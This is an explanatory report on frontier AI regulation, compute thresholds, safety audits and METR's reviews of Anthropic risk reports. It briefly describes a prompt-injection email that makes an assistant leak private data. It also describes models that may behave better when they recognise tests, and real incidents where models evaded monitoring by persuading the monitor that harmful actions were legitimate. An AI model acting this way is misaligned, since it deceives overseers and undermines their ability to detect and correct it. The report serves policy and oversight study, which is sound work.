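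Both pairs of concerns can be valid, and the 2023 paper presents its proposals as an addition to rules on present harms. But legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff. How much of either to devote to frontier models depends on how likely the severe risks are and how soon they might arrive, and the paper lists both among its main uncertainties. The hacking incidents of 2026 have since made the cyber risk less hypothetical. They also involved models not yet released, which supports the paper's view that rules applying only at release would start too late.

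### Whether rules should cover models or their uses

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around these refusals. Some write prompts that lead a model to ignore its training, which is called jailbreaking. Others use prompt injection. For example, an email that looks innocent to its recipient could contain text that causes an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to the attacker. Anderljung and colleagues describe reliably controlling powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem.

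Part of the difficulty is that the same ability can be helpful or harmful. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda. Its developer usually cannot see which one a user is writing, and removing the ability would prevent both.

This is also the best argument for regulating uses instead of models. If harm depends on context, the law should address the person who chooses the context. Christina Montgomery of IBM took this position before the Senate in May 2023, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act was built on a similar idea. Existing law already forbids many of the worst uses, including fraud and making biological weapons, whether or not the offender used a chatbot. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who gave feedback on the paper, argued in a July 2023 essay that developers cannot make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse. In his view, strict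 licensing would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments.

The case for regulating how models are used is strong for banks, employers and hospitals. They can be found and fined, they have reputations to protect, they know what they are using a model for, and regulators already supervise many of them. Anderljung and colleagues accept that sector-specific rules are valuable, but point out that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are much harder to regulate. A ban on making pathogens has little effect on an attacker who expects to die or lives beyond the reach of the police. In such cases the developer may be the last party in the chain that the law can influence.

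Governments can also defend against misuse without restricting the model. Someone who wants to build a pathogen from a model's instructions would probably need to order DNA, and governments could require the companies that make it to screen their orders. The paper supports such screening as a complement to regulating models. The better these other defences are, the weaker the case for restricting the model itself. But each danger needs its own defence, and nobody can build one against an ability that hasn't been discovered yet.

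### Whether capabilities spread too fast to control

Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Running one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways a model's capabilities can reach people who couldn't build it themselves. The developer can publish the weights, other developers can reproduce the model, or someone can steal it.

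In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had leaked them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. In March researchers at Stanford used LLaMA and sample answers from an OpenAI model to build an imitation of ChatGPT, called Alpaca, for less than $600, though later research found that this method does not match the abilities of the larger model. Reproducing a model from scratch took longer. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it, and independent researchers needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

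If a dangerous ability can spread this way, a regulator has to act before the weights leave the developer's computers. But rapid spread also makes regulation less useful, because if competitors elsewhere could match a handful of American companies within a year or two, rules for those companies would only delay the danger. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that companies might move to countries with looser rules, and suggest that a country apply its rules to any model offered to people there, wherever the developer is based. They also say that if millions of people could afford to train such models, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences. Their proposals therefore depend on capabilities being expensive to create and fairly cheap to copy.

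Restrictions on publishing weights would also deprive academics and small companies of open models. A company with thousands of employees can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can. Anderljung and colleagues concede that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and propose subsidies for smaller developers and clear exemptions for models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

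They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, which they thought might impose excessive burdens. They wanted governments to develop standards and gather information first, and to consider licences if models became risky enough. Toner and Fist similarly thought that a register of large models was feasible at once, but that compulsory testing was premature because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. The premises of the September 2023 case support a duty to report more clearly than its other steps. The case for a power to delay a release is weaker, because that power requires a regulator that can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

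### Ways to define the models that a rule covers

People who agree that the law should cover frontier models may still disagree about which models those are. Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of the term. The first is a model that advances the state of the art, which stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. The second is any model above a certain level of risk, so the category keeps growing as new models join old ones that remain dangerous. Toner and Fist preferred the first meaning because it directs the government's attention to the models that people understand least. The 2023 paper uses the second, although some of its contributors preferred the first.

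If the rules apply during development, a company must be able to tell before training whether they will cover its model. The legal definition should also be precise, hard to evade and easy to update, and it should cover all dangerous models without burdening harmless ones. Each of the main candidate definitions fails at least one of these requirements.

| Criterion | Can a developer apply it before training? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
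|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Only as a forecast | Closest to the danger itself | Depends on tests that can miss abilities |
| Training compute | Yes | Simple and measurable | Becomes outdated as training methods improve |
| Revenue | Yes | Spares small companies | Has no direct connection to danger |
| Use | No, except as a forecast | Reflects how many people a model affects | Omits unreleased models |

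Capability is the most logical criterion, since dangerous abilities are the reason for having the rules. But a developer can measure it only after training at least part of the model, and the 30 million tokens in the British cyber test show how easily a measurement can be too low. There is also no agreed scale on which to set a threshold. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same amount of extra heat. Ten more points on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may reflect a large advance or a trivial one. A legislature could avoid needing a general scale by listing specific dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much.

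Revenue is much easier to check. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies and universities most of the paperwork. But a start-up can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything, and its model would be no safer than an identical one from a company with large sales.

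A threshold based on use could resemble the EU's rules for very large online platforms, which apply to services with many users. It would suit harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as misinformation, but not those caused by a thief who steals a model before release or by a single skilled attacker who uses one.

Any definition limited to general-purpose models will also omit some dangerous narrow ones. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems to other laws, reasoning that someone who builds a dangerous narrow model usually knows what it is for. President Biden's order partly addressed this gap by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

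### How a compute threshold works

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer plans it in advance and can measure it objectively. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts developers who could not afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold, and estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more at 2023 prices.

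Outsiders can estimate the figure with the rule of thumb already applied to Llama 2:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

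6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of the 10^26 used in US state laws. The developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The formula is approximate. It leaves out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those should be counted.

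Developers may try to evade compute thresholds. Toner and Fist compare these thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might look for creative ways to account for the compute used to train a model, or publish a model just below the threshold and leave someone else to train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal rules on publishing the weights of models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold.

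A more basic problem is that more capable models can be trained below a fixed compute threshold each year. Better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the standard historical estimate as a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the EU's threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about a sixfold reduction each year, which would lower the requirement to 4.6 × 10^23, less than Meta used for the largest Llama 2.

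MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 produced a much faster rate, between 16 and 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that this result came mainly from including a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected the analysis to agree with earlier work if those models were excluded. The disagreement matters because one proposed remedy, a threshold that falls automatically, would need an agreed rate.

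The threshold needs to change over time, and whether it should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. If legislators are worried about a particular danger, such as help with pathogens, the threshold should fall as models with that ability become cheaper to produce. If they want to watch the most advanced models, it should rise as developers build larger ones.

### Frontier models below the American threshold

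In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification that the figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

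The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above the line. If they are, a law covering any company with a model above 10^26 operations would still cover Anthropic, but duties that apply model by model would not extend to its smaller models, however capable. A rival that trained only efficient models below the line could avoid the law altogether.

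The disclosure also showed how little outsiders had known about the compute these models used. Nesov had estimated that some Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and now lowered that estimate, and Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high. A regulator that wants to enforce a compute threshold will have to require developers to report how much compute they use.

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would bring many of these models back within the rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill used that number in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the costs could favour well-funded laboratories over small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks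 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models took roughly 10^27 operations, so the proposed threshold was about 100 times too low to identify them.

Kaplan's statement four days later weakened that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. But the worry about start-ups remained. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and many of them will be building models that are no longer remarkable. A low threshold with a revenue condition would exempt most of these companies, but it would also exempt a rich start-up without sales.

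Another possibility is to measure something closer to capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any later training. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his main evidence, which is that models with similar or better loss can be less capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which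 Kaplan thought might bring its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposed combining tests of a finished model's abilities with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building new AI systems.

Toner and Fist describe two ways for a law to combine criteria. One starts with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and adds other models that meet further criteria. The other starts with a broad definition and lets companies show that they should be exempt. The EU's AI Act has elements of both, because a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe, but would fall outside an American rule based only on a 10^26 threshold,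 even if it were the most capable model on the market.

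## What a safety audit examines

A legal duty to have AI models audited has little effect until someone decides what the auditor will check. An audit has five parts: an object, a standard, evidence, an auditor and a reported opinion. The object may be a model, a company's procedures or a single claim the company has made. The standard may be a statute, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy. The auditor gathers evidence, judges whether the object meets the standard, and reports that opinion to people who could not have checked for themselves.

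Some audits have no standard that the system must meet. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, specifies which rates auditors must calculate for each sex and race, but not what result a tool must reach. An employer can publish poor figures and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law against discrimination.

### Audits and other kinds of check

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. It might show that a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. An auditor can use that score as evidence, but must also check whether the questions were relevant, whether the company reported all its results, and whether 60% is low enough to support a claim that the model is safe.

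Red-teamers search for failures. If they get a model to explain how to make a poison, they have proved that the model can do so, but if they don't, the model may be safe or they may have run out of time or ideas.

Certification can follow an audit. The certifier grants or refuses a certificate depending on whether the object meets a published standard, while an auditor can also report that the evidence supports only part of a company's claim. Government inspectors differ from private auditors mainly in their legal powers. A food inspector can usually enter a factory without the owner's consent, but a private auditor sees only what the contract allows. Britain's AI Security Institute falls between the two because it is a public body but depends on developers' cooperation.

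### Auditing the company, the model and the application

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposed three layers of audit. A governance audit examines how the developer is run, including who can stop a release and how the company tracks risks. A model audit examines the model before release, and often its training data. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions.

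A governance auditor might find that nobody at the company has authority to delay a launch, or that managers never see worrying test results. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, which a governance audit alone would not reveal. A model auditor could find a dangerous ability but, like the developer, cannot foresee every product built on the model. An application auditor can check whether a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, but learns little about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

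Mökander and colleagues argue that governance, model and application audits give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. If a model auditor finds that a model invents drug doses, the application auditor knows to test a hospital chatbot built on it for that fault, and the governance auditor can check whether the developer warned the hospital. The scheme also allows for governance audits of companies that build on a model, since those companies make safety decisions too.

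An application audit takes place only after an application exists, so it could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 hacking incidents, which involved unreleased models.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor's conclusions depend on access. The table lists four kinds, each of which answers questions that the others may not.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
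|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the product and read what the company publishes | Whether certain failures occur in the released product | What the company knew, and how unreleased models behave |
| Query access | Send many inputs to a chosen version of the model | How often the model fails on those inputs | Whether other inputs would produce worse results |
| Model internals | Examine the weights and calculations, and retrain the model | Whether a dangerous ability lies behind the model's refusals | How the company uses, guards and monitors the model |
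| Staff and documents | Read internal records and interview employees | What the company tested, found and decided | Whether the records are complete and the tests were sound |

Query access is also called black-box access because the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least this level of access. Querying provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and lets an auditor look for problems before users encounter them. It also carries less risk than giving the auditor the model's weights. AI is unusually well suited to this method because an auditor can put thousands of questions to a model far more easily than to a company's employees.

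*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model's safeguards instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests, as someone who stole the weights could, and then see what information it can provide. The company's documents and records of its own tests help the auditor decide where to look.

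The two positions are compatible, because one sets the minimum for any useful audit and the other describes what a rigorous audit requires. They differ more on how far auditors can trust a model's outputs. The case for query access depends on the model behaving in practice as it does when an auditor questions it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

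Companies can also grant one kind of access without another. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, has examined several of Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that material would help attackers or competitors, but outside experts could see it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

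Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (2026) describes the terms of that access. The six have company hardware and office space, but Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, without specific approval, the internal design of its models. It considers that design likely to be valuable to rivals and rarely relevant to risk. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can demand the removal of certain types of information and has the final say on what those types cover. METR may still state publicly how much access it had.

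### How much confidence an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as work with two parts. Outsiders rigorously check what a frontier developer claims about safety and security, and they judge its systems and practices by the standards that apply. Both parts require deep, secure access to information that the company has not published. An outsider's tests of a public chatbot are useful, but they don't count as an audit of its developer under this definition.

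The definition covers four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. It also covers the whole company, including models that only employees use. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might expect to, including METR, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. Their central point does not depend on that interest. An auditor's report of no serious problems means something very different if the auditor searched freely than if the auditor read only documents the company had prepared.

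Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Auditors would take even less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends AAL-1 for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. It acknowledges that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise to detect a determined deception.

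A higher level does not make an audit opinion last longer, because developers change their models and the software around them, sometimes within days of an audit. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor the rest automatically. METR (2026) likewise considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than checking one model at each release.

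An audit opinion is also more credible when the auditor is independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Anthropic asks that its evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. But Akinai reports that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work because the pooled or public funds it would prefer do not exist.

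### An audit from scope to opinion

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no significant help to a novice who wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and hires an auditor to check the claim before release.

The auditor first has to make the claim testable. "Material" is vague, so the auditor and developer agree that help is material if it raises a novice's chance of success by at least five percentage points compared with using the internet alone. They also agree to test the model with and without its safeguards, because users may get around them. If the developer had insisted on testing only the version with safeguards, the auditor would have had to say so in the opinion.

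Next, the auditor looks at the developer's evidence. The records show that its testers stopped each attempt after a few minutes and never connected the model to a search engine. The auditor also learns from interviews that an earlier version did worse on one test that the developer's summary left out. The auditor decides not to rely on the summary, although none of this proves the claim is false.

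The auditor then runs a trial in which 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that requires skills similar to those needed to make a pathogen, because asking volunteers to make a real one would be unethical. Half use the internet alone, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other half also use the model without its safeguards, and 14 succeed. The difference of four points is below the agreed limit. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the model might be useless to novices or might more than double their chances. Four times as many volunteers would only halve that range. The auditor must also judge whether the harmless procedure is a good substitute for the dangerous one.

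The developer reads a draft to correct factual errors and identify details that would help an attacker. The auditor can accept those corrections without softening the conclusion. In the published opinion, the auditor might then report finding no material help from the model, but add that the evidence was too weak to rule it out. The opinion would name the version tested, note what the developer had removed, and lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools. The law would determine whether the developer could release the model anyway.

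A real review of a similar claim involved less experimental work and more reading. In July 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published a trial review of Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks in an earlier risk report. According to Akinai, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk with new types of weapon was low but considerably uncertain. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review.

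### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review concerned a different danger, misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its August risk report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. It based this on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, that they were very unlikely to have a hidden tendency to misbehave severely in all situations, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from more occasional misbehaviour.

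Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked whether the section's argument was sound. They described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and began before METR received its employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion in response to Anthropic's comments.

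METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. If so, a more capable model with the same safeguards may not be safe. METR also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

One of METR's objections was to the benchmark Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. According to Akinai, METR found that the benchmark missed some tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Some of those incidents also fell into a category of misbehaviour that the report had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on that whole part of the argument.

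The internal version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also saw a higher risk in two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research. The public report therefore gave too favourable a picture, even though both versions reached the same conclusion. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, have the monitoring system red-teamed from end to end, and extend the list of dangers to include AI undermining the company's own safety decisions.

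Giving auditors deeper access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to describe what was missing and how much it mattered, but readers had to trust that description.

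### Following a plan and having a good plan

A compliance audit examines whether a company did what a rule or its own plan required, while a safety audit in the stricter sense examines whether doing so makes the model safe enough. The developer in the invented example would have complied with its plan if it had promised three tests and passed all three, even though its testers gave up after a few minutes. A company could also fail a compliance audit by skipping a required signature on a harmless model.

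A developer's safety report can reach the right conclusion without providing enough evidence for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The claim was probably right, but Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample, among other problems. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests.

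Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model can cross that threshold without being dangerous, because an early warning is meant to leave time to prepare. An auditor who looked only at the level of risk could have missed a possible problem with how the company was applying its policy.

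Compliance is usually easier to check. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a company ran a test, and a regulator can penalise the company if it did not. The auditors may reasonably disagree on whether the test was good enough, particularly while experts have no settled standards. But checking a company against its own plan lets the company control the standard. Anthropic recorded in its August report that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. An auditor checking only compliance would apply the new thresholds without asking whether the change was justified.

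## Proposals to make audits compulsory, and the first laws

In 2023, most people who called for compulsory audits of frontier models wanted a public authority to set the standard, and several wanted it to keep models that fell short off the market. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require such audits. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor to check that it has followed the law's disclosure rules and its own published safety plan. But the state sets no minimum level of safety, and the law does not block a release after a bad audit.

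### The proposals of 2023

Three weeks after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations to governments. The first was to require independent auditing and certification of certain AI systems. The institute contrasted the EU's draft AI Act with NIST's voluntary framework. It also proposed requiring companies to complete a risk assessment before using very large amounts of computing power, so some checks would come before training.

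At the Senate hearing in May, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. It would apply safety standards based on tests for particular dangers, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. He also wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met those standards.

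Anderljung and colleagues set out three "building blocks" in July: a process for developing safety standards, registration and reporting rules to keep regulators informed, and ways to make companies comply. The initial standards they suggested would have developers assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts scrutinise it, base the release decision on the results, and monitor for new problems afterwards. Enforcement could begin with voluntary certification. If that proved too weak, a supervisory authority could impose fines, and a government could eventually require a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one.

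Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for legislation in September. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit any company that applied. The senators also wanted companies to be legally accountable for harm.

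In October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They wanted regulators to have access to advanced models before release, to test whether a model could replicate itself, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared.

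| Proposal | What would trigger the check | Who would carry it out | What could follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, April | Release of certain systems; use of very large amounts of computing power | Independent auditors for certification | No certificate, or no access to the computing power |
| Altman, May | Capability above a set level | Independent experts, alongside a licensing agency | Loss of the licence |
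| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Plans to release a frontier model | The developer, with scrutiny by outside experts | Fines, or refusal of a licence if the law required one |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Application for a licence | The oversight body | Refusal of the licence |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October | Plans to release an advanced model | Regulators | Measures matched to the danger, up to a pause in development |

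All five proposals put at least some of the checking before release, but they differed on who would do it. Private auditors could start sooner, since a government would not have to recruit testers. Regulators could demand access and would not depend on the developer for fees. None of the proposals specified what result a model would need to pass.

In the survey for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that "AGI labs" should commission third-party audits of their models. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The same share supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues had invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to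 rate 50 statements about what these labs should do, and 51 replied.

The survey is good evidence that audits had more than fringe support among specialists, including those at the companies. It is weaker evidence of support for a legal mandate. The researchers chose whom to invite, and 41 of those people did not answer. The statements were also about what companies should do, and someone can think a company should hire an auditor without wanting the government to require it. The general statement about audits also did not specify how much the auditor should see or what should happen after a bad report.

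### How a licence differs from a duty to be audited

A licensing requirement and a simple audit requirement differ most when the evidence is unclear. In the invented trial with 200 novices, the auditor found no evidence that the model materially helped with making a pathogen, but could not rule it out. A law that required only an audit would let the developer publish that opinion and release the model the same day. If the developer instead had to prove safety to get a licence, the regulator would probably refuse one, or at least demand a larger trial.

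A licensing authority can stop a dangerous release, but it can also hold back a harmless and useful model for months because nobody can prove the model is safe. The authority also needs enough expertise to judge the evidence itself. An audit law requires less of the government and delays releases less, but it relies on customers, investors, courts or regulators to react to what the auditor reports. If they ignore the report, or the developer has removed the important parts, the audit may change very little.

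Legislators can combine the two. A law could require each company to hold a licence, as banks do, instead of licensing each model, and make keeping the licence depend on regular audits. It could also allow releases by default but give an official the power to halt one in an emergency. The official would then have to find the problem and act in time, a burden that a licence puts on the company.

### California's SB 1047

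The first serious attempt to require audits of frontier models by law was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

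From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report on its compliance and internal controls. The developer would have published the report with sensitive details removed. Because the rules included a limit on risk, the compliance audit would have had to consider whether the developer's protocol was reasonable, as well as whether the developer had followed it.

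The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill should have considered whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. In his veto message, he did not criticise the audits. He made a reasonable case for covering other models as well, but did not explain why the largest ones should go without an independent check.

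After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured public disclosure backed by third-party verification, but the law that followed adopted only the disclosure.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

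Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and most of it took effect in January 2026. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also follow that framework, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

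An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The enacted law requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requires a company to describe its own policy but not to have an audit.

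Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state is likely to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group also objects that the law sets no minimum for the framework, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company that later found a promise inconvenient could publish a new framework without it.

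The criticism about verification concerns a gap in enforcement. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but officials have to learn of the breach from an employee, an incident report or the company itself. An audit could fill much of this gap, though it would not provide the missing minimum standard.

New York took a similar course. Early drafts of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required third-party audits, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would still have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments replaced this ban with disclosure requirements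 similar to California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect in January 2027.

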